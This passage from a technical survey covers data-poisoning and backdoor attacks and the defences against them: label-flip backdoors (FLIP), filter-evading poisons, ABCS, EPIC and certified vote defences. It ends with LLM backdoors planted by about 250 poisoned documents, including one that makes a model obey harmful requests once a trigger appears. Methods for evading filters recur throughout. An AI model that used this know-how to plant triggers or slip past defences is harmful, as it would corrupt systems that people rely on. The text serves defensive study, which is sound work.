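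Suppose ten training labels contribute the following amounts to the prediction for one test image, and the model answers "truck" when the sum is positive:

$$5+4+3+2+1+1+1+1-3-2 = 13$$

Flipping a label reverses the sign of its contribution. Flipping the label worth 5 lowers the sum to 3, and then flipping the one worth 4 lowers it to −5, so an attacker can change the answer with two chosen flips. Only four of the 45 possible pairs of labels would do this, so two random flips succeed about 9% of the time.

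Rosenfeld and colleagues attacked a real model in this way, one test image at a time. They trained only the top layer of a network, on fixed features, using Dogfish, a data set with 1,800 training images of dogs and fish. Their attack, which they describe as rudimentary, changed the prediction for more than 99% of the test images by flipping at most 23 training labels per test image, or 1.3% of the total. Each test image had its own set of flips, so the result does not mean that one set of 23 would ruin the whole model.

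### Backdoors planted with labels alone

A backdoor attacker usually puts the trigger into some of the training images, but Jha and colleagues showed that changing labels alone is enough. In their attack, FLIP, the trigger first appears when the finished model is in use.

FLIP starts with a model that has learned an ordinary backdoor from images that carry the trigger. It then searches for labels that would make each step of training on unaltered images resemble a step in the backdoored model's training. Finally, it flips the labels for which the search most strongly favours a wrong class. Because the search uses the gradients of whole batches, the images it selects need not look like the trigger.

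In the main experiment, the attacker wants a ResNet-32, a small image-recognition network, to call a truck a deer whenever a faint wave pattern covers the picture. The results are averages over ten runs on CIFAR-10:

| Labels flipped | Share of all labels | Accuracy on ordinary images | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 92.4% | 0.1% |
| 150 | 0.3% | 92.3% | 12.4% |
| 300 | 0.6% | 92.1% | 54.9% |
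| 500 | 1% | 91.7% | 87.2% |
| 1,000 | 2% | 90.7% | 99.4% |
| 1,500 | 3% | 89.9% | 99.8% |

With 1% of the labels flipped, accuracy falls by less than a point and the backdoor works on seven trucks in eight.

Jha and colleagues also relabelled randomly chosen truck images as deer. Planting a working backdoor this way took about ten times as many flips, and accuracy dropped rapidly. This baseline is still more targeted than random relabelling, because the attacker chooses both classes.

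The attack's success depends on the trigger and on what the attacker knows. With a trigger of only three altered pixels, flipping 1,500 labels gave a success rate of 29.9%. Labels designed for a ResNet-32 worked on 98% of triggered images when the victim trained a ResNet-18 instead, but on only 40% when the victim retrained the last layer of a large pretrained network. The attack weakened more when the attacker knew only part of the training data than when the attacker guessed the wrong type of network.

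### Filtering out the flipped labels

*Anti-Backdoor Coreset Selection via Cumulative Entropy* (Zhao and Wressnegger, 2026) treats coreset selection itself as a defence against backdoors. A filter that deletes suspicious labels can also count as coreset selection that keeps a large fraction of the data. *Space Over Statistic, Retraining Over Ranking* (Dey and Islam, 2026) tests several filters against FLIP with 3% of CIFAR-10's labels flipped, then trains a new network on what each filter kept. The defender in these tests has no clean labels and does not know that an attack has taken place.

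Loss was a poor guide to which labels had been flipped. Dey and Islam measured each label's loss using a network fully trained on the poisoned data. Loss detected flipped labels with an AUROC of 0.89 when the attacker wanted trucks classified as deer, and 0.76 when the attacker wanted dogs classified as cats. A loss filter that caught 90% of the flipped labels would also delete 14,382 correctly labelled images in the truck attack and 29,393 in the dog attack. The flipped labels still have higher losses than most correct labels, so the counting bound of Horváth and colleagues applies. A method that kept the highest-loss examples could do no better than random selection when keeping anywhere from about 12% to 88% of the data in the truck attack, or from about 42% to 58% in the dog attack.

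A filter's features made a larger difference than the rule applied to them. One rule scores an image by the share of its 20 nearest neighbours that have a different label. In the dog attack, its AUROC was 0.55, close to guessing, with features from the poisoned network. It was 0.97 with features from DINOv2, a public network trained without labels, and 0.995 with features from a network of the same architecture as the poisoned one, but trained on clean labels. So the poor result came from fitting the flipped labels, not from learning features from labels in general. The scoring network in the DeepCore protocol has the same weakness.

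Another filter compares each image's DINOv2 features with the average features of every class, and flags the image if they match another class better than the one it is labelled as. The table compares this class-centre filter with SPECTRE, the defence that Jha and colleagues recommend. SPECTRE looks for statistical traces of poison in the poisoned network's features.

| Attack | Filter | Images deleted | Accuracy | Attack success rate |
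|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truck to deer | None | 0 | 89.5% | 99.7% |
| Truck to deer | SPECTRE | 10,000 | 90.9% | 1.0% |
| Truck to deer | Class-centre | 2,981 | 92.2% | 0.2% |
| Dog to cat | None | 0 | 89.3% | 94.7% |
| Dog to cat | SPECTRE | 10,000 | 89.1% | 51.3% |
| Dog to cat | Class-centre | 2,728 | 91.9% | 24.3% |

The class-centre filter removed the truck backdoor and restored nearly all the lost accuracy. It was only partly successful against the dog backdoor. After filtering, the network still classified 24% of triggered dogs as cats, compared with 6% for a network trained on clean labels.

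A higher AUROC did not always mean a safer model. In the dog attack, Confident Learning, a widely used method for finding label errors, had an AUROC of 0.959, slightly above the class-centre filter's 0.951. But after the same number of deletions, the attack success rate was 67% with Confident Learning and 26% with the class-centre filter. Confident Learning ranked fewer of the flipped labels among the most suspicious examples, which are the ones deleted.

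### Attackers who know the filter

FLIP takes no account of filters. Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018), in *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*, asked what happens when the attacker plans for them. They tested five filters, each of which deletes the most abnormal 5% of the training points in every class. Three of them use the same kind of evidence as selection methods described earlier:

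| What the filter deletes | Selection method that uses similar evidence |
|---|---|
| Points far from the centre of their class | HyperCore |
| Points far from their class centre along the line that joins the two centres | – |
| Points with a high loss | SmallLoss |
| Points that fit the main directions of variation in the data badly | – |
| Points far from their fifth-nearest neighbour | SubZeroCore |

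In Koh and colleagues' experiments, the attacker knows the clean training data, the test data and the victim's training procedure, and adds poisoned points equal to 3% of the clean data. The victim trains a linear support vector machine on the points that remain after filtering. Koh and colleagues ran each filter separately and judged each attack by its result against the filter that resisted it best. Test error rose from 3% to 24% on the Enron data set of spam and ordinary email, and from 12% to 29% on IMDB film reviews. The filters failed because they deleted the wrong points, even though they deleted more in total than the attacker had added.

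One of the two ideas that made this possible was to put the poisoned points close together. Six points in the same place are all at distance zero from their fifth-nearest neighbour, so the neighbour filter doesn't flag them. Placing the points together also defeats the loss filter, because a model that fits one of them fits them all, so their losses are low. Koh and colleagues proved that for a support vector machine with two classes, an attacker loses no power by using only two distinct points, one per class, provided that the filter accepts a convex region for each class.

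The other idea was to constrain the attacker's optimisation to points that the filter would accept. This works against filters based on class centres, because a small share of poisoned data can barely move the centres. A faster version chooses a bad model in advance and then looks for data that would produce it. On Enron, it reached 17% error in 27 seconds, compared with 286 minutes for a gradient-based search.

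At the same 3%, the attacks raised error on Dogfish only from 1% to 8% and hardly changed it on handwritten ones and sevens. The experiments used linear models, and the attacker created new points instead of relabelling existing ones. An attacker who can only relabel has less freedom but can still concentrate the flips on images that resemble one another.

None of the older attacks that Koh and colleagues tried got past the five filters, so a test that used only those attacks would have made the filters look safe. Random relabelling is an even easier test, because its errors are independent and anomaly detectors are good at finding isolated anomalies.

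Dey and Islam tested an attacker who has the defender's scoring code and DINOv2 features but can only change labels. The attacker flips only labels whose scores stay below a limit. In the dog attack, the class-centre filter caught 1.4% of these flips and the neighbour filter caught 58.5%, although the neighbour filter had done worse against the original attack. The neighbour score can take only 21 values, which leaves the attacker little room for fine adjustment. With the same allowance, the attacker could place 579 flips below the class-centre limit but only five below the neighbour limit.

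Avoiding a filter made the attack much weaker, however. When the attacker avoided one of the two filters, deleting 5% of the data lowered the success rate by only four or five points, to between 14% and 24%. Even without a filter, then, these attacks succeeded far less often than the original, which worked on 94.7% of triggered dogs. Switching to the filter that the attacker had not planned for did not help. Catching more flipped labels also helped little. One filter found 45% of them and another found 28%, but the resulting success rates differed by about two points.

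An attacker can hide more relabelled images when the two classes are more alike. Dey and Islam counted the images whose new label would still match the labels of at least half their neighbours. They found 265 dog images that could be labelled "cat" this way, but no truck images that could be labelled "deer". Requiring the attacker to meet even a loose limit on the neighbour score cut the truck attack's success rate from 99.9% to 1.7%.

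These figures are again lower bounds, because the attacker chose which labels to flip under the limit without rerunning FLIP's search with the limit built in. A better search might find stronger hidden flips.

### What a certificate adds

Certified defences avoid this guesswork by proving a statement about every possible attack of a given size. For a test input $t$, let $f(t;\tilde y)$ be the prediction of a model trained with labels $\tilde y$. The certified radius is the largest number of flips that cannot change the prediction, however the attacker chooses them:

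$$r(t) = \max\{\,r : f(t;\tilde y) = f(t;y)\ \text{for every}\ \tilde y\ \text{that differs from}\ y\ \text{in at most}\ r\ \text{labels}\,\}$$

A certificate is a proven lower bound on this radius. Certified accuracy at $r$ flips is the share of test inputs that the model classifies correctly with a certificate of at least $r$. This measure assumes that the attacker can choose a different set of up to $r$ flips for each test input, so it is conservative when the attacker must use the same set for all of them. The victim can calculate certificates from data that may already contain flips. If the certificate for a prediction is 100 and the attacker flipped 80 labels, the clean labels would have led to the same prediction, though it may still be wrong for other reasons.

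Rosenfeld and colleagues obtain certificates by using random relabelling as the defence. In principle, the victim makes many copies of the training set, flips each label in each copy with probability $q$, trains a model on every copy and takes a majority vote. If the attacker changes only a few labels, the collection of noisy copies looks much the same as before, so a large majority survives. With two classes and a share $p$ of the models voting for the winner, the prediction is safe against $r$ flips as long as

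$$r \le \frac{-\log\big(4p(1-p)\big)}{2(1-2q)\,\log\frac{1-q}{q}}$$

If 99% of the models agree, the formula certifies 19 flips when $q$ is 40% and none when $q$ is 10%. More noise gives a larger certificate for the same majority, but it also makes that majority harder to reach. Certifying 100 flips at $q$ = 10% would require fewer than one model in $10^{153}$ to disagree, which no feasible amount of sampling could establish.

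Rosenfeld and colleagues therefore use a linear classifier on features learned without the labels in question. Its predictions are weighted sums of the training labels, so they can calculate a bound on the vote without training any of the noisy copies. They also give a more exact bound that certifies about twice as many flips as the formula. On CIFAR-10, half the test images were correctly classified and certified against 175 flips, or 0.35% of the labels. On Dogfish, certified accuracy at 23 flips was 81.3%, compared with less than 1% for the undefended model under attack.

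### Counting votes

*Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) uses a simpler argument that also works for deep networks. It splits the training set into non-overlapping parts, trains one model on each part and takes a vote of their predictions. A flipped label lies in only one part, so it can change only one vote.

Suppose 1,000 models vote on a picture, with 620 votes for "truck", 250 for "automobile" and the rest for other classes. The attacker's best use of a flip is to move one vote from "truck" to "automobile", which narrows the gap of 370 by two. After 184 flips the count is 436 to 434, and "truck" still wins. One more flip produces a tie. Levine and Feizi give ties to the class that comes earlier in the list, here "automobile", so the certificate is 184. In general, with $n_c$ votes for the winner $c$,

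$$r = \left\lfloor \frac{n_c - \max_{c'\neq c}\big(n_{c'} + \mathbf{1}[c' < c]\big)}{2} \right\rfloor$$

where the last term is 1 if the rival class comes earlier in the list and 0 otherwise.

The certificate can never exceed half the number of parts, but more parts leave fewer labels for each model. When the attacker can change only labels, the images themselves are trustworthy, and all the models can share features learned from the full set of images without labels. On CIFAR-10, this kept the loss of accuracy small:

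| Parts | Labelled images per part | Accuracy | Flips certified for half of the test images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1,000 | 90.9% | 25 |
| 250 | 200 | 90.3% | 124 |
| 1,000 | 50 | 89.0% | 392 |

If the attacker can also add or remove images, the models can no longer share those features. In that case, the best result on CIFAR-10 was a certificate against nine added or removed images, at 70.2% accuracy.

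The vote argument extends to backdoors. The victim can count the votes on a picture that carries the trigger, and a certificate means that the poisoned labels did not change the answer. *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) adds the assumption that the trigger would not fool a model trained on clean data. For comparison, 392 flips is fewer than the 500 that FLIP used to reach an 87% success rate against an undefended network.

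Levine and Feizi's argument assumes that a single flip is always enough to change a model's vote, which is often too cautious. Suppose ten models vote 8 to 2 for "truck" over "automobile". By the formula, the prediction is safe against two flips, because three changed votes would produce a tie. If each of the eight models needs at least 40 flips in its own part before it changes its vote, the attacker needs at least 120 flips to force a tie, so the certificate rises from two flips to 119.

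Mohgaonkar and colleagues calculate these numbers for each model and then find the fewest flips that would overturn the vote. In one setting on CIFAR-10, they certified a median of 219 flips with ten parts and 173 with 1,000, so dividing the data more finely weakened the guarantee. The medians cover only correctly classified test images, and the base models differ from those of Levine and Feizi, so the figures are not directly comparable with the 392 above. The calculation is exact for idealised networks of infinite width but only approximate for real ones. A single model of this kind, without a vote, still had useful certified accuracy at 1,000 flips, or 2% of the labels.

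### How a selection step can void the guarantee

The vote argument requires that one flipped label affect only one part. Levine and Feizi therefore assign each example to a part by a rule that depends on that example alone, or on the images without their labels. A selection method that uses all the labels can break this requirement. If a scoring network trains on the whole data set, one flip changes its weights and so changes every example's score. The kept images could then change in all 1,000 parts, and a gap of 370 votes would no longer guarantee that the prediction stays the same.

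Even a much simpler rule weakens the certificate. Suppose each example's score depends only on its own image and label, and the method keeps the highest-scoring tenth of the whole data set. Flipping one label can bring one example into the selection and push another out. If the victim assigned the parts before selection, one flip can affect two parts, so the certificate falls from 184 to 92. If selection comes first, a flip can do more damage, because the version for label flips assigns each image to a part by its position in a sorted list. Swapping one kept image for another then moves every image between them to a neighbouring part.

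The victim can keep the guarantee in two ways. The first is to divide the data and then select within each part, using a scoring network that has seen only that part's labels. Selection is then part of training a single model, and the theorem holds for any deterministic training procedure. This is hard to do with many parts, because keeping a tenth of a 50-image part leaves five images, fewer than the number of classes in CIFAR-10. The second is to select from the whole data set without using labels, for example by running k-Center Greedy on features from a network such as DINOv2. Flipped labels cannot change that selection. Equal class budgets would make the selection depend on labels again, as would SubZeroCore's rule, which selects within each labelled class.

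Randomised smoothing has a related difficulty, although its guarantee holds for any learning procedure, including one that begins by selecting data. Rosenfeld and colleagues can calculate the vote only because the prediction is a weighted sum of the labels with fixed weights. If the labels also decide which examples the method keeps, the weights change with every noisy copy. The victim would then have to repeat selection and training on each copy and estimate the majority vote by sampling. Sampling can certify robustness to only a few flipped labels unless the noise is heavy.

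## Backdoors and poisons with correct labels

An attacker who can edit images as well as labels can give the network an easy rule to learn instead of an error to memorise. In the Blend attack, the attacker faintly mixes a cartoon cat into some training images and labels them all "airplane", so the trained network classifies any picture containing the cartoon as an airplane. These poisoned examples are easier to fit than randomly relabelled ones, so a selection method can pass either test and still fail the other.

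### Why a trigger is easy to learn

When 2,500 images, or 5% of CIFAR-10, are randomly relabelled, their labels have nothing in common, so the network has to memorise them one by one. The same number of images poisoned by Blend share both a pattern and a label. A training step on one of them also lowers the loss on the rest, so their loss tends to fall early. *Anti-Backdoor Learning* (2021) uses this early drop to defend against backdoors. It isolates the lowest-loss images after a short training run, then makes the network unlearn them.

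Some selection rules use the network's uncertainty instead of its loss. A common measure is entropy, which is zero when the network puts all its probability on one class and highest when it spreads the probability evenly:

$$H(x) = -\sum_{c} p_c(x)\,\log p_c(x)$$

Some invented predictions, each split between two classes, show how the scores differ:

| Image | Probability of the assigned label | Length of error vector | Entropy |
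|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary truck | 0.97 | 0.04 | 0.13 |
| Ambiguous truck | 0.55 | 0.64 | 0.69 |
| Frog labelled "truck" | 0.02 | 1.39 | 0.10 |
| Frog with the trigger, labelled "airplane" | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.06 |

EL2N, which keeps the examples with the longest error vectors, ranks the ordinary mislabelled frog first and the frog with the trigger last. A rule that keeps the examples with the lowest losses reverses this order. If that rule keeps a tenth of the data and all 2,500 poisoned images have losses low enough to be kept, they make up half the subset, compared with 5% of a random subset. A rule that keeps the examples with the highest entropy ranks both frogs below the trucks here, because entropy does not depend on the assigned label.

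Some backdoors lack this shortcut. In FLIP, a label-only attack by Jha and colleagues, no training image contains the trigger, and the flipped labels had higher losses than most correct ones.

### How selection scores treat a backdoor

Zhao and Wressnegger poisoned 5% of CIFAR-10 with the Blend attack, used standard scores to select subsets, and trained a ResNet-18 on each. They did not select the same number of images from every class, because that could bring in more images with the attacker's label. Without a defence, the attack works on at least 95% of triggered images.

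EL2N did best of the standard scores. Networks trained on the subsets it selected had high accuracy on ordinary images and an attack success rate of only 2–6%. With the label noise that Horváth and colleagues used, however, selecting data with EL2N had reduced accuracy to chance.

The result depends on how EL2N is computed and on the attack. Zhao and Wressnegger added up each image's errors over the epochs of training, whereas Paul and colleagues averaged them over separate runs. A version that used a single epoch was much less effective. EL2N failed against WaNet, which warps the image slightly instead of adding a pattern. Networks learn this backdoor more slowly, so its poisoned images look less easy. GraNd and the forgetting method also preserved accuracy but did not reliably stop even Blend.

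Three uncertainty scores gave erratic results when computed at a single epoch. They were entropy, margin (the gap between the two highest probabilities) and least confidence (one minus the highest probability). The subset sometimes contained almost no poison, but more often a lot.

k-Center Greedy lets poison in for a different reason. If the poisoned images form their own group in feature space, the method has to take at least one of them to cover that group, however easy they are to learn. Zhao and Wressnegger also rejected Glister and DeepFool, because these geometric and boundary-based alternatives gave unstable results, kept too much poison or lowered accuracy too far.

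Adding up uncertainty over many epochs made it far more reliable. Late in training, the network is confident about almost every image, so small fluctuations can reverse the order of a clean image and a poisoned one. Suppose the network's uncertainty is 0.1 higher for the clean image on average, but the difference has a standard deviation of 0.2 across epochs. A single reading would then put the two in the wrong order about 31% of the time, and the average of 40 independent readings less than 0.1% of the time. Readings from neighbouring epochs are correlated, so the real improvement is smaller. At $k$ = 40%, accumulated entropy and accumulated margin both selected subsets with almost no poison, but accumulating least confidence did not help enough.

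### Anti-Backdoor Coreset Selection

Zhao and Wressnegger turned accumulated entropy into a full defence, Anti-Backdoor Coreset Selection (ABCS). The score is an image's average entropy over $T$ epochs, after rescaling each epoch's values so that they run from 0 to 1:

$$\text{CENT}(x) = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\frac{H_t(x)-\min H_t}{\max H_t-\min H_t}$$

The defence has four stages:

1. Warm up. Train a network on all the data for ten epochs. Count the images whose entropy over these epochs is above the average for images that the network classifies as labelled. This count becomes the size of the subset.
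2. Accumulate entropy. Train for another 40 epochs, adding each image's rescaled entropy to its total after every epoch.
3. Unlearn uncertain images. Within each of those 40 epochs, before measuring entropy, take the images with above-average entropy and briefly train the network to be less sure of them.
4. Retrain. Keep the images with the highest totals and train a new network on them from scratch.

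The unlearning stage replaces each uncertain image's label with a nearly uniform distribution over the classes. With ten classes and the published setting, this distribution gives 19% to the assigned class and 9% to each of the others. Its entropy is 2.27, just below the maximum of 2.30. Few poisoned images enter this stage because the network is already confident about most of them, so the gap between the poisoned images and the uncertain clean ones widens. A low learning rate and a penalty on weight changes keep the network from forgetting too much. Unlearning matters most against slowly learned backdoors such as WaNet, where accumulated entropy alone leaves some poison in the subset.

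These are the results for six of the eight attacks on CIFAR-10:

| Attack | What the attacker does to the images | Share of data kept | Subset contamination | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | Adds a small coloured square | 54.5% | 0.00% | 1.0% |
| Blend | Mixes in a faint picture | 53.9% | 0.00% | 0.8% |
| CLB | Alters images of the target class, keeping their correct labels | 54.5% | 0.00% | 0.9% |
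| WaNet | Warps the image | 57.8% | 0.20% | 0.9% |
| Low Frequency | Adds a smooth pattern | 54.9% | 0.19% | 3.0% |
| Adaptive Blend | Mixes in only some pieces of a faint picture | 56.0% | 0.54% | 5.7% |

Averaged over all eight attacks, ABCS reduced the attack success rate to 1.8% and kept accuracy at 94.4%, the same as training without a defence. The best earlier defence in the comparison, Harvey, averaged a 15.3% success rate, and Adaptive Blend succeeded against it 75% of the time. On clean CIFAR-10, ABCS reached 94.8% accuracy, compared with 94.6% for ordinary training. Selection and training together took about as long as one ordinary training run.

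ABCS removes poison by removing nearly all the easy images. Against Blend, it discarded about 23,000 images, of which 2,500 were poisoned and more than 20,000 were clean. Accuracy stays high because the remaining half of the data is informative, but a much smaller subset would reduce it. With accumulated entropy and Blend, accuracy was 94.7% at $k$ = 50% and 90.9% at $k$ = 30%. Zhao and Wressnegger list the large subset, the lack of theory and the remaining weakness against Adaptive Blend as limitations.

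ABCS might do badly on the random-relabelling test. Until the network memorises the wrong labels, a frog image labelled "truck" has about the same entropy as any other frog image, so the method should keep both at similar rates. Once memorisation begins, the network may divide its probability between "frog" and "truck", which would raise the mislabelled image's entropy and make the method more likely to keep it. This is a prediction, because the published experiments do not test ordinary label noise.

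### Attackers who make their poison uncertain

An attacker who knows that the victim keeps uncertain images will want poisoned images to look uncertain. Zhao and Wressnegger tried several ways of achieving this:

- Poisoning the images with the highest accumulated entropy raised the success rate against ABCS to 6.4% for WaNet, 8.2% for Low Frequency and 11.7% for Adaptive Blend. A more elaborate search, which started with half the data poisoned and repeatedly restored the least uncertain images, did no better for the two triggers tested.
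- Taking all the poisoned images from one class left the average success rate below 5%.
- Releasing only the informative half of CIFAR-10 removed most of the easy clean images that ABCS would normally discard. Success rates stayed below 5%, but accuracy fell by 1.2 to 1.9 points.
- Assigning one of four different triggers to each poisoned image slowed down learning of the backdoor, but no trigger worked on more than about 2% of images.

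The most damaging method combined a backdoor with label noise. The attacker gave some triggered images random labels instead of the target label, so the trigger no longer predicted a single label. Each cell shows the attack's success rate without a defence, then with ABCS. IAB is an attack that generates a different trigger for each image.

| Trigger | 10% random labels | 30% random labels | 50% random labels |
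|---|---|---|---|
| Blend | 95.0% → 2.4% | 85.1% → 3.9% | 64.7% → 9.7% |
| WaNet | 90.5% → 3.3% | 80.9% → 3.4% | 78.6% → 8.7% |
| Low Frequency | 97.0% → 8.9% | 88.0% → 11.5% | 71.4% → 24.0% |
| IAB | 98.8% → 5.7% | 89.5% → 9.8% | 71.3% → 30.0% |

Random labels weaken the backdoor but also hide it. For IAB, randomising half the labels instead of a tenth lowered the attack's success by 28 points against an undefended network but raised it by 24 points against ABCS. An attacker who expects the defence would accept that trade-off. A stronger attack may exist, because all these tests reuse existing triggers and none optimises a new one to keep the network uncertain throughout training.

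### Poisons whose labels are all correct

An attacker can also leave every label unchanged and still make the network misclassify one chosen picture. *Have You Poisoned My Data?* (De Gaspari, Hitaj and Mancini, 2024) gives the example of an attacker who slightly alters photographs of cats so that the network will later call one particular dog a cat. The altered pictures still look like cats, so a human checker would approve their labels. The dog's photograph needs no trigger and never appears in the training data.

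Gradient Matching shows how this works. The attacker looks for small pixel changes $\delta_i$ that make the average gradient of the poisoned images resemble the gradient of the target picture with the wrong label:

$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\nabla\ell(x_i+\delta_i,\,y_i)\ \approx\ \nabla\ell(x_{\text{target}},\,y_{\text{attacker}})$$

Here $m$ is the number of poisoned images. A training step on them then moves the weights roughly as if the training set contained the dog labelled "cat". No label is wrong, so even a perfect label-error detector would find nothing to remove.

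A filter for wrong labels can still help against attacks that push the altered cats towards the dogs in feature space, where they look like mislabelled dogs. De Gaspari and colleagues measure each image's features at several depths of a pretrained network and delete images whose features match another class better than their own. They found that the poisoned images their filter missed did not help the attacker.

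### Selection by gradient isolation

Yang, Liu and Mirzasoleiman (2022), in *Not All Poisons are Created Equal*, had also found that many poisoned images contribute nothing. They took 500 images altered by Gradient Matching and tried different combinations to find the smallest set that made the attack succeed. Only about 8% of the images (40) were effective when the network trained from scratch, compared with about 90% when it trained only a new last layer on fixed features, because a much shorter gradient is easier to match.

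The effective poisoned images stood out by their gradients. Each starts from a different cat and moves towards the same target during training, so for a while its gradient differs from those of both ordinary cats and the other poisoned images. The effective images didn't have the highest loss, nor were they the ones the network was least confident about. Deleting images by either measure removed too many clean ones and left the attack working.

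Their defence, EPIC, deletes such isolated images as training proceeds:

1. Train on all the data for a warm-up period of 10 to 30 epochs.
2. Within each class, use the Facility Location rule to choose representative images, called medoids, that lie close to the rest in gradient space. Their number is set at 10–30% of the data.
3. Assign every image to its nearest medoid.
4. Delete each medoid that represents only itself.
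5. Continue training, and repeat steps 2 to 4 every few epochs.

Suppose seven images labelled "cat" have gradients at positions 0, 1, 2, 6, 7, 8 and 20 on a line. The best three medoids are at 1, 7 and 20. The first two represent three images each, and the one at 20 represents only itself, so EPIC deletes the image at 20. Craig applies nearly the same rule to gradients but keeps the medoids, so it would train on that image.

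Yang and colleagues tested the defence on CIFAR-10 with 1% of the images poisoned. The attacks included Sleeper Agent, a backdoor whose trigger does not appear in the training images, and Feature Collision and Bullseye Polytope, which place the poisoned images on or around the target in feature space.

| Attack | What the victim trains | Attack success, without → with EPIC | Accuracy, without → with EPIC |
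|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient Matching | Whole network, from scratch | 45% → 1% | 95.0% → 90.3% |
| Sleeper Agent | Whole network, from scratch | 78.5% → 11.6% | 94.4% → 88.3% |
| Bullseye Polytope | Last layer only | 86% → 1% | 94.7% → 94.8% |
| Feature Collision | Last layer only | 40% → 0% | 94.7% → 94.8% |
| Bullseye Polytope | Whole network, from pretrained weights | 80% → 0% | 92.2% → 92.4% |

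When the network trained from scratch, the protection lowered accuracy by five to six points. Using fewer medoids made the drop smaller. With 10% of the data as medoids, Gradient Matching succeeded 2.3% of the time and accuracy was 92.5%. A theorem limits how much EPIC's deletions can disturb the training loss, but it does not guarantee that the deletions include the poison.

To defeat EPIC, an attacker would need poisoned images with similar gradients. In the seven-image example, a second poisoned image at position 21 would share a medoid with the one at 20, and EPIC would keep both. Koh and colleagues had used the same idea to get past older filters. Yang and colleagues acknowledge this weakness and did not test the attack, but they expect such images to be hard to make and possibly less effective.

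Later comparisons were less favourable to EPIC. In *Friendly Noise against Adversarial Noise* (2022), it had the lowest attack success rate in one test, 9.1%, but accuracy dropped to 86.2%. In *PUREVQ-GAN* (2025), Branch, Pooladzandi and colleagues found that EPIC reduced the success of Narcissus, a backdoor with correct labels, only from 44% to 27%. In fine-tuning, it reduced the success of Bullseye Polytope only from 46% to 42%. Accuracy was about 82% in both tests. Branch and colleagues were promoting a rival defence, and their Bullseye Polytope result conflicts with the fall from 80% to zero that Yang and colleagues reported, so the settings must matter a great deal. Narcissus may be harder to remove because its poisoned images all carry one pattern, which could give them similar gradients.

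### Attacks that need few examples

The standard noise test corrupts 5,000 CIFAR-10 labels, but a targeted attack may need only a few dozen images. In *Generating Potent Poisons and Backdoors from Scratch with Guided Diffusion*, Souri, Bansal and colleagues (2024) used an image generator to make starting pictures that were already close to effective poisons, then refined them with existing attacks. Human checkers assigned the intended class to 96.8% of the starting pictures, compared with 93% for real CIFAR-10 images.

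The attack made the network misclassify the target picture in 30% of trials with 25 poisoned images (0.05% of the training set) and in 70% with 50. A backdoor version with 50 poisoned images worked on 48% of pictures containing the trigger, and on 28% after the victim applied Anti-Backdoor Learning. The backdoor's trigger never appears in the training images, so the poisoned images contain no obvious shortcut that would give them unusually low losses.

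Preferring hard examples may not help either. Souri and colleagues found in Sleeper Agent that images with large gradient norms make the best starting points for a backdoor. GraNd would tend to keep these images if their gradient norms are also large in the victim's network.

Language models provide the most extreme contrast with a 10% noise rate. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), Souly, Rando and colleagues trained 72 models from scratch, ranging from 600 million to 13 billion parameters. Half were trained on about 20 tokens per parameter. The other half, all of the two smallest sizes, were trained on about 10 or 40. The attack was meant to make a model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase and write normally otherwise. Each poisoned document began with ordinary text, followed by the trigger and several hundred random tokens.

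The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size, even though the largest models saw more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest when trained on 20 tokens per parameter. The 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the largest models' training tokens. Corrupting 10% of the tokens would have required about 60,000 times as much poisoned text.

The number of poisoned examples also mattered more than their share of the training data in two other settings. When Souly and colleagues taught a partly trained model to switch from English to German after a trigger, success depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had seen. When they fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to obey harmful requests that contained a trigger, increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference to the attack's success.

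If a backdoor's success depends on the number of poisoned documents, subset contamination is a poor measure of safety against it. Suppose a backdoor needs 250 poisoned documents and the victim keeps a random tenth of the data. The attacker then has to plant about 2,500 documents for 250 to survive. If a selection method instead kept every poisoned document, the attacker would need to plant only 250. Contamination in the largest model's subset would still be only about 0.0016%, far below the percentages in the noise experiments. Souly and colleagues did not test data selection, so this calculation assumes that their finding also holds for selected subsets.

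Souly and colleagues' gibberish backdoor might be easy to filter out. No model can predict random tokens, so the poisoned documents keep a high loss even after the model has learned the trigger. A rule that discards unpredictable text would probably catch many of them. The German text in the language-switching attack is fluent, so it would be much harder for such a rule to detect. Further training on clean text slowly weakened the language-switching backdoor, at a rate that depended on how the poisoned examples had been mixed into the data. The researchers did not test whether backdoors planted this early survive the later training that turns a language model into an assistant.
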